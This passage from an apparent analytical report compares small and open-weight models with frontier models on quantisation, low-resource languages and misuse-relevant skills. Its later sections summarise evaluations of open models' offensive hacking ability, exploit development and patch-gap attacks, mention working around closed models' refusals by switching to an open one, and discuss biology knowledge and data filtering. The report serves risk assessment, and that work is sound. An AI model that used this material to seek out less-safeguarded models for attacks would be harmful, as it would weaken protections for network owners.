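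Compressed versions of the same model can score similarly and still fail in different ways. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) includes a Polish-language task in which an 11-billion-parameter model had to average two of four temperature readings without calling tools. The model succeeded once in ten attempts at 8 bits and never at 4 bits. The 8-bit version usually averaged all four readings, while the 4-bit version refused the task.

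Models lose ability faster when quantised below 4 bits. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some loss of ability at 4 bits and a significant loss at 3. Quantisation may harm the smallest models most. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), it cut Gemma 3 1B's score from 23.9 to 8.7 per cent, and Qwen3 0.6B's score without reasoning from 62.3 to 16.8 per cent.

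#### Bonsai 27B

Bonsai 27B, PrismML's compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B, comes close to the lower limit of one bit per parameter. PrismML published average scores by category, all with reasoning on. The last column, calculated from those scores, is the original's odds of a correct answer divided by the 1-bit version's.

| Category | Original, 16 bits | Ternary, 1.71 bits | 1-bit, 1.125 bits | Ratio of odds |
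|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 1.8 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 1.7 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 1.8 |
| Agent tasks and tool calling | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 2.1 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 1.9 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 1.8 |

The 1-bit version loses 3.6 percentage points in mathematics and 14 in tool calling, and PrismML describes mathematics and coding as nearly untouched. But the original model was already near the ceiling in mathematics, where two of the four tests are GSM8K and MATH-500. The 1-bit version makes 8.3 errors per 100 mathematics questions, up from 4.7. Measured by the odds of a correct answer, the losses are much more even, though tool calling still has the largest. Harder mathematics tests might show a bigger loss.

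PrismML's claim that the 1-bit version retains 90 per cent of the original's ability also needs adjusting. Seven of the 15 tests are in mathematics and coding, the two categories with the smallest losses in points. Dividing one raw score by another also gives credit for lucky guesses, and for that reason the project behind *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B* (2026) rejected such ratios. If guessing scored 25 per cent on the knowledge tests, the share retained there would be

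(73.4 − 25) ÷ (83.1 − 25) = 83 per cent

instead of the 88 per cent that the raw scores give.

There is little independent evidence on Bonsai 27B. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports that PrismML ran its tests on data-centre graphics cards, so they don't check the phone software. The developers of hipfire, which has its own format for compressed models, compared Bonsai's next-token predictions with those of a 4-bit Qwen3.6 27B on about 4,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which doesn't test how well Bonsai calls tools. A user's test, which techfordev reproduces, put an earlier model, Ternary Bonsai 8B, level with Qwen3.5-4B, which has half as many parameters.

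The most useful comparison for a phone owner would be between models that take up the same memory. The 1-bit version takes up 3.9 GB, which could instead hold an ordinary model with about 6 billion parameters at 5.3 bits each. PrismML's table doesn't show which of the two would do better.

### Which abilities go first

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) is a controlled study of eight small models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wang and Bagci damaged each model in seven ways, by increasing amounts. Four kinds of damage were random, such as adding noise to the parameters. The other three were two methods of pruning, which removes parameters, and GPTQ, a form of quantisation that they applied at 4 bits and below.

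The models did 16 short-answer tasks, each in four formats. They chose from options, wrote the bare answer, put it in JSON (a strict format that programs can read) or wrote it twice. A simple formula fitted the results well:

(accuracy after − chance) ÷ (accuracy before − chance) ≈ e^(−n × h)

The left side is the share of ability that survives, h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of a given task in a given answer format. Under compression, n was typically 1.4 times as large for giving a bare answer as for choosing from options, 2.1 times as large for answering in JSON and 6.5 times as large for writing the answer twice. Damage that leaves a model with 90 per cent of its ability to choose from options would therefore leave it with 86 per cent of its ability to give a bare answer, 80 per cent of its ability to answer in JSON and 50 per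 cent of its ability to write the answer twice.

Models also lost rare facts before common ones, although this pattern was weaker under quantisation than under pruning. Compression damaged addition more easily when there were more numbers to add. The tasks that withstood the most compression were those on which the original model strongly preferred the right answer to the best wrong one.

Formatting errors may explain part of Bonsai's loss in tool calling. In a separate test of function calls, Wang and Bagci found that 68 per cent of the errors caused by damage to the model were format failures, and that 77 per cent of those failures contained the right function and arguments. Just over half of the errors were therefore correct calls in the wrong format, which software that enforces the format might prevent. Wang and Bagci did not test PrismML's method, so Bonsai's loss may have other causes.

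The order in which tasks degrade is less useful for predicting what quantisation will do to a new model. Within each model, GPTQ harmed tasks in roughly the same order as random damage did, but the order in one model hardly predicted the order in another (a median correlation of 0.095, compared with over 0.92 for pruning). The order also failed to hold consistently for long reasoning, code and other extended answers. People using 4-bit models need to test their own model on their own kind of work.

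Earlier studies disagreed about whether compression harms knowledge or reasoning more. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings, and in nine of them the difference shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format. Users have little warning that compression has damaged a model, because its wrong answers remain fluent and its confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy.

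### Whether reasoning training has narrowed the gap

Reasoning training seems to improve average performance more reliably than robustness. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tests distilled models on simple puzzles that come in several versions with the same structure. Distilled models with 32 billion parameters strongly outperformed the largest models without reasoning training, but their scores fluctuated between versions. The small models that did badly on Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems were also reasoning models.

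The function-calling study found that compression hurt small reasoning models less than standard ones. It suggests that writing out the steps lets a model correct errors that quantisation introduces. But Wang and Bagci found that multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning, so the benefit may depend on the task or the compression method. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer small models may do better.

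### Reporting a score with its range

A useful report of a small model's score includes the average over several wordings, the lowest and highest scores, and the exact model file tested. An invented example is "71 per cent on average, 66 to 75 over five wordings, 200 questions, 17 GB 4-bit file, reasoning on".

The tester should choose wordings that users would plausibly type, and should do so before seeing any results. The report should state the number of wordings, because the range of scores widens as the tester adds more. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected range is about 5 points with three wordings, 7 with five and 9 with ten. When the model samples its answers at random, the tester can repeat one wording unchanged to see how much of the range is due to chance.

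The tester should read some of the failed replies and count answers in the wrong format separately from wrong answers. To measure how much compression lowers the score, the tester can run the uncompressed model on a rented server with the same questions and wordings. Any frontier model in the comparison should be tested with the same wordings.

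## Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, however many people speak it. About half of all websites use English, according to W3Techs (2026). Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers but accounts for about one in 8,000 pages in a 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web text. Amharic, with around 35 million speakers, accounts for about one in 22,000. The Gujarati and Amharic figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of Common Crawl's statistics.

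*Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 60 languages into four tiers by the number of such pages. The largest language in the top tier has 870 million. Yoruba, Swahili, Amharic and Gujarati are in the lowest tier, with 5,000 to 400,000 each, and Telugu is in the tier above.

### Languages share a model's parameters

A model has to store Yoruba in the same parameters as English. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured what this costs in 774 training experiments, using models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. When every language gets an equal share of the training text, the error in predicting text in any one of them is roughly

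L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the language being tested. The other letters are fitted constants. Each added language uses up some of the model's capacity (φ = 0.11), but it also slightly reduces how much text each language needs, because training on the others helps (ψ = −0.04).

Covering four times as many languages without making a model worse at any of them takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. A model that has to fit on a laptop can't add parameters, so the extra languages raise the part of its loss due to limited capacity as much as shrinking it by a factor of 1.4 would, from 4 billion parameters to 2.9 billion. Going from one language to 64 means quadrupling the number of languages three times, which is equivalent to shrinking the model by a factor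 of 2.7.

Adding languages also raises error more in smaller models. The published ratios imply that the exponent α is about 0.45, so the added error is about two and a half times as large at 1 billion parameters as at 8 billion. This is good evidence that size contributes to the gap, but the study covers only text prediction, and frontier models are probably far larger than any it tested.

Some languages have less training text than others. When models were trained only on Hindi or Swahili, training repeated the same text so many times that they learned less from each pass. A bigger model doesn't solve this, so scarcity holds back frontier models too. Training on other languages can make up for some of the missing text. English was among the five most helpful training partners for 19 of 30 languages, and languages that share a script interfered with each other less. Amharic and Telugu probably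 get less of this help because few other languages use their scripts.

### More tokens for the same sentence

Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, give common sequences of letters their own token. Most English words therefore take one token, while a word in a rare language may take several. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o, *Hello GPT-4o*, gives token counts for one greeting in 20 languages. The English version has 17 words and takes about 24 tokens. The Gujarati version takes 33 tokens and the Telugu version 45, down from 145 and 159 with OpenAI's previous tokeniser.

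The small model gpt-oss-20b splits text into tokens the same way as GPT-4o. Somide (2026) found in *The African Language Tax* that this tokeniser uses 7.4 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English, while Gemma 4's uses 2.5 times as many. A 128,000-token window holds about 105,000 English words with gpt-oss-20b's tokeniser but only 14,000 Amharic ones. These per-word counts exaggerate the difference between the languages, since one Amharic word can carry the meaning of several English ones. Even so, someone running a model at home to use in Amharic has good reason to prefer Gemma, because extra tokens use memory and slow every answer.

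High token costs don't seem to cause wrong answers. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation between token cost and GPT-4o's accuracy (r = 0.04). GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent on three tests in Amharic, which had by far the highest token cost, but only 37 per cent in Wolof, which had a low one. Somide attributes the difference to the amount of training text. The sample is small, though, and GPT-4o is a large closed model, so the result may not hold for small models.

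### The same questions in many languages

MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems, with the same problems translated into many languages. In Mofakhami and colleagues' tests, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 96.4 per cent in English but averaged 52.2 per cent in the other languages, with wide variation between them. A frontier model with a perfect score would lead it by only 3.6 points in English but by about 48 points on average in the other languages.

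It is less clear how much of that room frontier models use. On an African version of the same test, GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 74.8 per cent in Swahili, 64.8 in Yoruba, 49.2 in Amharic and 23.6 in Wolof. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares nine models on seven tasks in 14 African languages. All nine did better in English, and translating into African languages was especially hard.

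*Nsanku* (2026) compares 19 models on translation for Ghanaian languages. Even the best model, which was closed, did poorly, scoring 26.9. The best open-weight model, a version of the very large Kimi K2, scored 20.9, and the median was about 13.7. None of these results compares a current small model with a current frontier model in the same language, so they don't show how many months small models lag in Yoruba or Telugu.

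A user can measure the gap directly by having a fluent speaker translate about 100 questions with definite answers, then giving both versions to a small model and a frontier model:

extra gap = (frontier − small, in the language) − (frontier − small, in English)

If the frontier model leads the small model by 5 points in English and 30 in Yoruba, the extra gap in Yoruba is 25 points. Subtracting the English gap removes the part of the small model's weakness that isn't specific to Yoruba. The English questions must be hard enough that neither model gets nearly all of them right, or the extra gap will look too large.

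### Averages that hide the gap

For multilingual performance, developers often quote scores on MMMLU, the MMLU knowledge test translated into 14 languages. Ten of these, including German, Japanese and Arabic, are in Mofakhami and colleagues' top two tiers, and only Swahili and Yoruba are in the lowest. A small model that trailed the frontier by 30 points in Swahili and Yoruba but matched it in the other 12 languages would average only 4.3 points lower. If it had the same 30-point gap but led by 5 points in the other 12, the averages would be equal.

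Mofakhami and colleagues compared two small models that had to reason in the language of the question. In the highest-resource tier of languages, Qwen3.5-4B scored 61.5 per cent and Tiny Aya L2-Thinker scored 58.8. In the lowest tier, Qwen was more than 25 points behind. Anyone choosing a model for Yoruba therefore needs its Yoruba score, or at least its average for languages with a similar amount of text.

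### Thinking in English, answering in another language

Most open collections of reasoning traces are in English, so distilled models tend to reason in English whatever language the question is in. Reasoning in English usually gives the best accuracy. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model reasoning in English outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model reasoning in another language.

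A model that reasons in English still has to understand the question in its original language. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), translation mistakes caused 77 per cent of the wrong answers on MGSM in low-resource languages when the model reasoned in English, compared with 30 per cent in high-resource ones. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o mini judged the cause of each error. They suggest that a small model can know the mathematics a problem requires and still get it wrong by mistranslating the question.

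A user who doesn't read English can't check reasoning written in it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues that an English reasoning trace is a defect for Greek users, because the trace is part of what they need from the model. But forcing a model to reason in another language can greatly reduce its performance. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) isolates this effect by asking questions in English and making the model reason in a low-resource language such as Swahili or Telugu.

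| Model | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 13.2% | 3.2% |

Some of the fall comes from the problems getting harder, but it was much steeper than when the models reasoned in English. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, misunderstood concepts made up 14 per cent of errors on Telugu questions when models reasoned in English and 28 per cent when they reasoned in Telugu. Models also got stuck repeating themselves in low-resource languages.

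Training reduces the loss considerably. The same paper found that for languages with little or moderate amounts of text, 1,000 traces in the language worked as well as 20,000 in English. Mofakhami and colleagues trained Tiny Aya L2-Thinker on translated traces in 44 languages, with fewer than 5,000 traces for most languages. The model reasoned in the user's language more than 93 per cent of the time. On five of six tests, its accuracy outside English was at most 2 to 3 per cent below that of a matching model trained to reason in English. On the sixth, a set of harder mathematics problems called PolyMath, it scored 11.1 per cent and the English-reasoning model scored 18.6 per cent.

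Everyday reasoning therefore carries over to other languages with a modest amount of training, but competition mathematics carries over less well. Training on mathematics alone can also leave a model weak at open-ended writing. M-Thinker-7B, trained on mathematics in five languages, scored 32.6 on PolyMath in languages other than English but only 30.0 out of 100 on open-ended writing, compared with 85.8 for L2-Thinker.

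### Small models built for particular regions

Cohere's Tiny Aya has 3.35 billion parameters and covers 70 languages. *Tiny Aya* (2026) describes a general version and three regional ones. The general version beat the slightly larger Gemma 3 4B at translation in 46 of 61 languages, according to Intelligibberish's *Cohere's Tiny Aya*.

Mofakhami and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison with Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows Tiny Aya's lead, in points, when neither model is told which language to reason in. The Tiny Aya version compared is the one trained to reason in English.

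| Test | Lead in English | Lead in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | −3.6 | +18.6 |
| PolyMath (harder mathematics) | −7.3 | −21.2 |
| MIST-OEG (open-ended writing) | +4.5 | +5.4 |
| Marco-Bench-MIF (following instructions) | +34.2 | +29.0 |
| GlobalPIQA (practical common sense) | −13.0 | −6.3 |
| Macaron-MCQ (local culture) | Not tested | +5.6 |

Tiny Aya wins four of the six tests outside English, but only MGSM clearly shows an advantage from its language training. Its lead at following instructions is just as large in English. On PolyMath, it trails Qwen by more in other languages than in English, though Qwen's English score there is oddly lower than its average in other languages. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes Tiny Aya.

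An outside study, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), is less favourable. It finds that Tiny Aya does best in the languages with the most text and underperforms in those with little or moderate amounts. The study includes Abkhaz and a form of Nahuatl, which Cohere probably didn't train Tiny Aya for, so these languages may account for part of the weakness.

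The Indian company Sarvam built a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with 2.4 billion active parameters, and devoted a substantial part of its training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam claims the best results for a model of its size in 22 Indian languages, but this claim doesn't show how the model compares with larger ones.

*The African Languages Lab* (2025) gives a more extreme example of what training can do. The project fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on African languages and compared its translations with Google Translate's, using a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation.

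| Language | Fine-tuned 1B model | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Twi | 46.8 | 31.5 |
| Yoruba | 30.9 | 21.1 |
| Swahili | 72.3 | 75.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 24.7 | 70.3 |

The model scored only 9 in Swahili before fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, a model small enough for almost any phone can compete with a major commercial service at translating some languages. The fine-tuned model remained far behind in Kinyarwanda, which the paper attributes to Google's larger supply of training data.

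These results fit the view that small models lag partly because of where developers put their effort. A model can become vastly better at Swahili without getting larger, which has not been true of its recall of rare facts. Size still seems to matter for local knowledge. Magistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 49.6 per cent on Macaron-MCQ, 7 points above Tiny Aya, even though its developer trained it to reason in only a few major languages. A large model given as much Yoruba text as a small regional one would probably outperform it, since by Longpre and colleagues' formula, adding languages reduces a larger model's performance less.

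## Capabilities open to misuse: hacking and biology

When a skill can do harm, a long lag gives people time to prepare. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but it loses those options once anyone can download the parameters. Until an open model catches up, people who defend computer networks or public health can use the stronger closed model to find and fix weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions the term "adaptation buffer" for this period.

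For misuse, it matters how far open-weight models of any size lag behind the frontier, because anyone can rent servers to run a model that is too large for a laptop. Small models raise a further concern because they can run on a laptop, without a server company that might notice misuse.

### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026, AISI published its first figures for this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai). One test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular security skill. The other used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

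| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, but that estimate leaves out the last row. Sonnet 4.5 was already behind the frontier in hacking when it came out, so DeepSeek's lag behind the frontier on the range is longer than the 7 months between the two releases. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

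The result for narrow tasks is the more reliable of the two, because it draws on many more tests. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, although only 8 of the 70 tasks were expert-level. When AISI reran the comparison with 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens per task, the open models matched the same closed models as before. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so their scores may be slightly too low.

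Other testers give similar figures. Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to measure how long a task models can complete, and estimated that open models are 5.7 months behind the best closed models, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. It also found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

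The most recent estimate of the lag is slightly longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an Epoch AI index built only from hacking tests. The best open-weight model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

#### Whether hacking lags more than other skills

Epoch AI estimated that open models lag by four months across all subjects, or six months by a stricter count. The first estimate suggests that hacking lags more than general ability, but the second is hardly different from the figure for hacking.

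CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 lags less in hacking than in overall ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that in hacking the model matches Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, while overall it matches GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Hacking therefore does not always lag more, and whether it does may vary by developer.

The lag also differs between hacking tests. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was behind both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, so someone looking only at CyberGym would miss the lag. Z.ai ran these tests itself, and if it used the public versions of the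 closed models, the safeguards may have lowered their scores. The government institutes test closed models with those safeguards switched off.

### Kimi K3 against the best closed models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on general tests in July 2026 but was much further behind at hacking. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table's 76 per cent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

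| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model can score 32 per cent without reaching the top level, where an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 reached that level in none of 41 tasks, so its true success rate there is probably below about 7 per cent.

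The institutes did not convert the gap into months, but a minimum can be estimated from earlier scores. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench. The frontier had therefore passed Kimi K3's 32 per cent at least three months before Kimi K3 came out. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other, but that difference is much smaller than the gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview.

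Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones range once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times in ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. The range has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately included, so completing it is weaker evidence that a model could attack well-defended networks.

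Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports more favourable results. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, uses a set of multi-stage attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025, and closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one in Irregular's tests, which implies a lag of roughly four to six months behind closed models. It solved none of the tasks in a harder set, which involves finding new flaws in real software.

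The two assessments are compatible because Irregular records when an open model first succeeds, while the institutes compare open models' average results with those of the newest closed models. An open model can reach a milestone soon after the frontier does and still be far behind the newest closed models, which have improved in the meantime.

### Missing skill or missing stamina

Open models do worse on the ranges than on narrow tasks either because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they lose track of what they're doing during a long task. AISI says its results don't show which explanation is right. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, which is consistent with both.

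Irregular's findings suggest that GLM-5.2 trails leading closed models more in stamina than in technical skill. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 shows about as much technical depth as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on self-contained tasks. It often got through the early stages of longer scenarios but never finished one, whereas the three closed models did better from start to finish. Irregular attributes Kimi K3's improvement mainly to keeping track of a long attack and recovering from setbacks.

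The completion rates offer a rough check on whether errors compounded at a constant rate. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, an average of 17 steps would imply about 96 per cent success per step, and Kimi K3 would finish about a quarter of its attempts, but it finished only a tenth. A few steps beyond its skill could explain the shortfall. So could luck, since a model with a true completion rate of a quarter would finish at most one of ten attempts about 24 per cent of the time. Many more runs, or runs that start from the middle of the range, would better distinguish between these explanations.

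ExploitBench results suggest a lack of skill more than a lack of stamina, because each task concerns a single flaw and the best closed models reach the top level in about half of the tasks. Stamina still matters somewhat, since a task can take hundreds of actions.

Clark offers a broader explanation in *Import AI 465*. He suspects that open models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones, and that Moonshot may have tuned Kimi K3 to well-known benchmarks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

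### Did teachers that refuse leave a gap?

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 is stronger in general than at hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about attacks, so if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would have included many examples of programming and office work but few of exploit development. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable.

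This is the outlet's hypothesis. The two institutes don't make the claim, and Kratsios' accusation remains unproven. The results for Kimi K3 would look the same if Moonshot had never used Claude and had spent little effort on hacking.

Results from other open models cast doubt on this explanation. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's hacking lag was shorter than its overall lag. A shortage of hacking examples should have had the opposite effect, unless Z.ai made up for it in some other way. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on hacking, but also on translating programs and on abstract puzzles, which closed models have no reason to refuse. Open models seem to do badly on hard, unfamiliar tasks whether or not a closed model would have helped with them.

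This kind of gap need not last, either. A program can check whether an attack worked, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher model. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on practice tasks in controlled environments, and it became the best open model at hacking. Targeted training evidently mattered more than size, since GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, compared with 750 billion for GLM-5.2 and 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

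### Small models and hacking

Even GLM-5.3 would need about 160 GB at 4 bits per parameter, five times the memory of a 32 GB gaming card. Little is known about the hacking ability of models that fit on such a card. The British and American institutes' assessments above include no result for a current model known to have fewer than 40 billion parameters. The closest is CAISI's finding that GPT-5.4 mini equalled DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of hacking challenges, but the size of GPT-5.4 mini is unpublished.

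The most quoted evidence is *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by the security company AISLE. It reports that all eight models tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that one of the eight was a small model, gpt-oss-20b.

The test was much easier than the task Mythos Preview had faced. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a whole operating system, while AISLE gave the models the relevant piece of code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the models also had hints, including a description of the kind of flaw to look for. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a model that called every piece of code dangerous would have passed too. The result shows that small models can recognise some serious flaws when pointed to the right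 code, which is useful to a programmer checking a single function. The test doesn't measure the ability to carry out an attack.

Small models also do well on tests of security knowledge. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, fine-tuned for security work. On multiple-choice questions about threats, the 14- and 20-billion-parameter versions beat OpenAI's o1, released about ten months earlier, though Google's specialised Sec-Gemini v1 scored higher than both. On a test of tracing reported flaws to their causes, the 20-billion-parameter model came first. Defenders use these skills to sort reports, and the skills don't involve a long sequence of actions.

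Model size makes a larger difference in tests that require models to take more actions, though the models tested are old. In *DefenderBench* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.7 overall and Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7. In its simulated network intrusions, Llama 3.2 1B won 8 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 44 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo 47 per cent.

These results fit the pattern for ordinary agent work, in which small models come close to frontier models on single steps but fall behind over long jobs. The results are too old and too scattered to support an estimate of how long the lag is. The most direct way to measure it would be to run a current small model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, on AISI's narrow tasks and cyber ranges.

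### How long defenders have

How long defenders have before open models catch up depends on what counts as catching up. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. If one completion is enough, defenders had about three months. No open model in these tests had met the stricter standard of completing the range more often than not.

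A lag measured before a jump in the frontier may also be a poor guide to the time after it. AISI warns that its 4 to 7 months can't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest advances it had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. If open models stayed 6 to 7 months behind that trend, they would need

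7 + 6 = 13 to 7 + 7 = 14 months

to match it, which means May or June 2027. This assumes that they advance at the old pace, and another model trained for hacking as deliberately as GLM-5.3 could get there sooner.

Frontier models have since improved again. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no planted route, in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on the range, so the date when an open model first solves it will be a good measure of how far open models lag this time.

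Defenders may have much less time to respond to individual flaws than to prepare for whole classes of ability. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox after its developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. For such flaws, the interval that matters is between publishing a fix and delivering it, which software makers can shorten themselves.

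Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The delay was short compared with a lag of several months, but it gave those partners a head start. Open models can help defenders too. According to Axios, the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on US models had stopped them from helping.

### Why expert biology might lag

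Biology tests draw on general scientific reasoning and specialist knowledge, which reach small models at different speeds. Open models are already close to the frontier in general scientific reasoning. In CAISI's tests on FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0. Specialist knowledge includes practical laboratory know-how that few people write down. Small models should trail for longer on specialist questions than on textbook ones, because reasoning can't supply details a model never stored, and models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling rare facts. Search can find published information but helps less with know-how that experts pass on in person.

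AISI's trends report shows when frontier models first outperformed people with PhDs or equivalent experience. The last column gives the report's relative scores converted to approximate percentages.

| Test | Experts' score | First frontier model to beat them | Best frontier score by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | About 61% |
| Solving problems in biology experiments | 44% | Mid-2024 | About 83% |
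| Solving laboratory problems from images | 42% to 64% | Mid-2025 | Not given |

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) measures rare practical knowledge more directly. Virologists wrote questions about problems in their own laboratory work, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists. Frontier models have therefore acquired much knowledge that was once hard to find. The lag for other models starts at the dates in the table.

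The end of that lag is much less certain. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. If that is right, very large open models can hold most of the relevant knowledge. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 can't confirm this because it records whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

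These assessments don't measure how long small models lag behind frontier models in biology. The closest substitute is Li's test of rare facts, on which small models scored far below GPT-5.5. That gap suggests a long lag, but few of Li's questions concern biology, and a developer could train a small model much more heavily on one narrow field than on others.

### Leaving knowledge out on purpose

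Because stored facts matter so much, a developer can also weaken a model by removing certain texts from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material on biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on that subject and about as well as the others on the rest.

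This shows that a lag in one field can be deliberate, and that a small model can lack dangerous knowledge without being worse at everything else. It doesn't show that filtering would work as well in a model a hundred times larger, which might piece together more from the remaining data. AISI describes the evidence for filtering as early and says it is unclear how precise and effective it will be in practice. Filtering also protects only the models whose developers choose to use it.

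### From test scores to the laboratory

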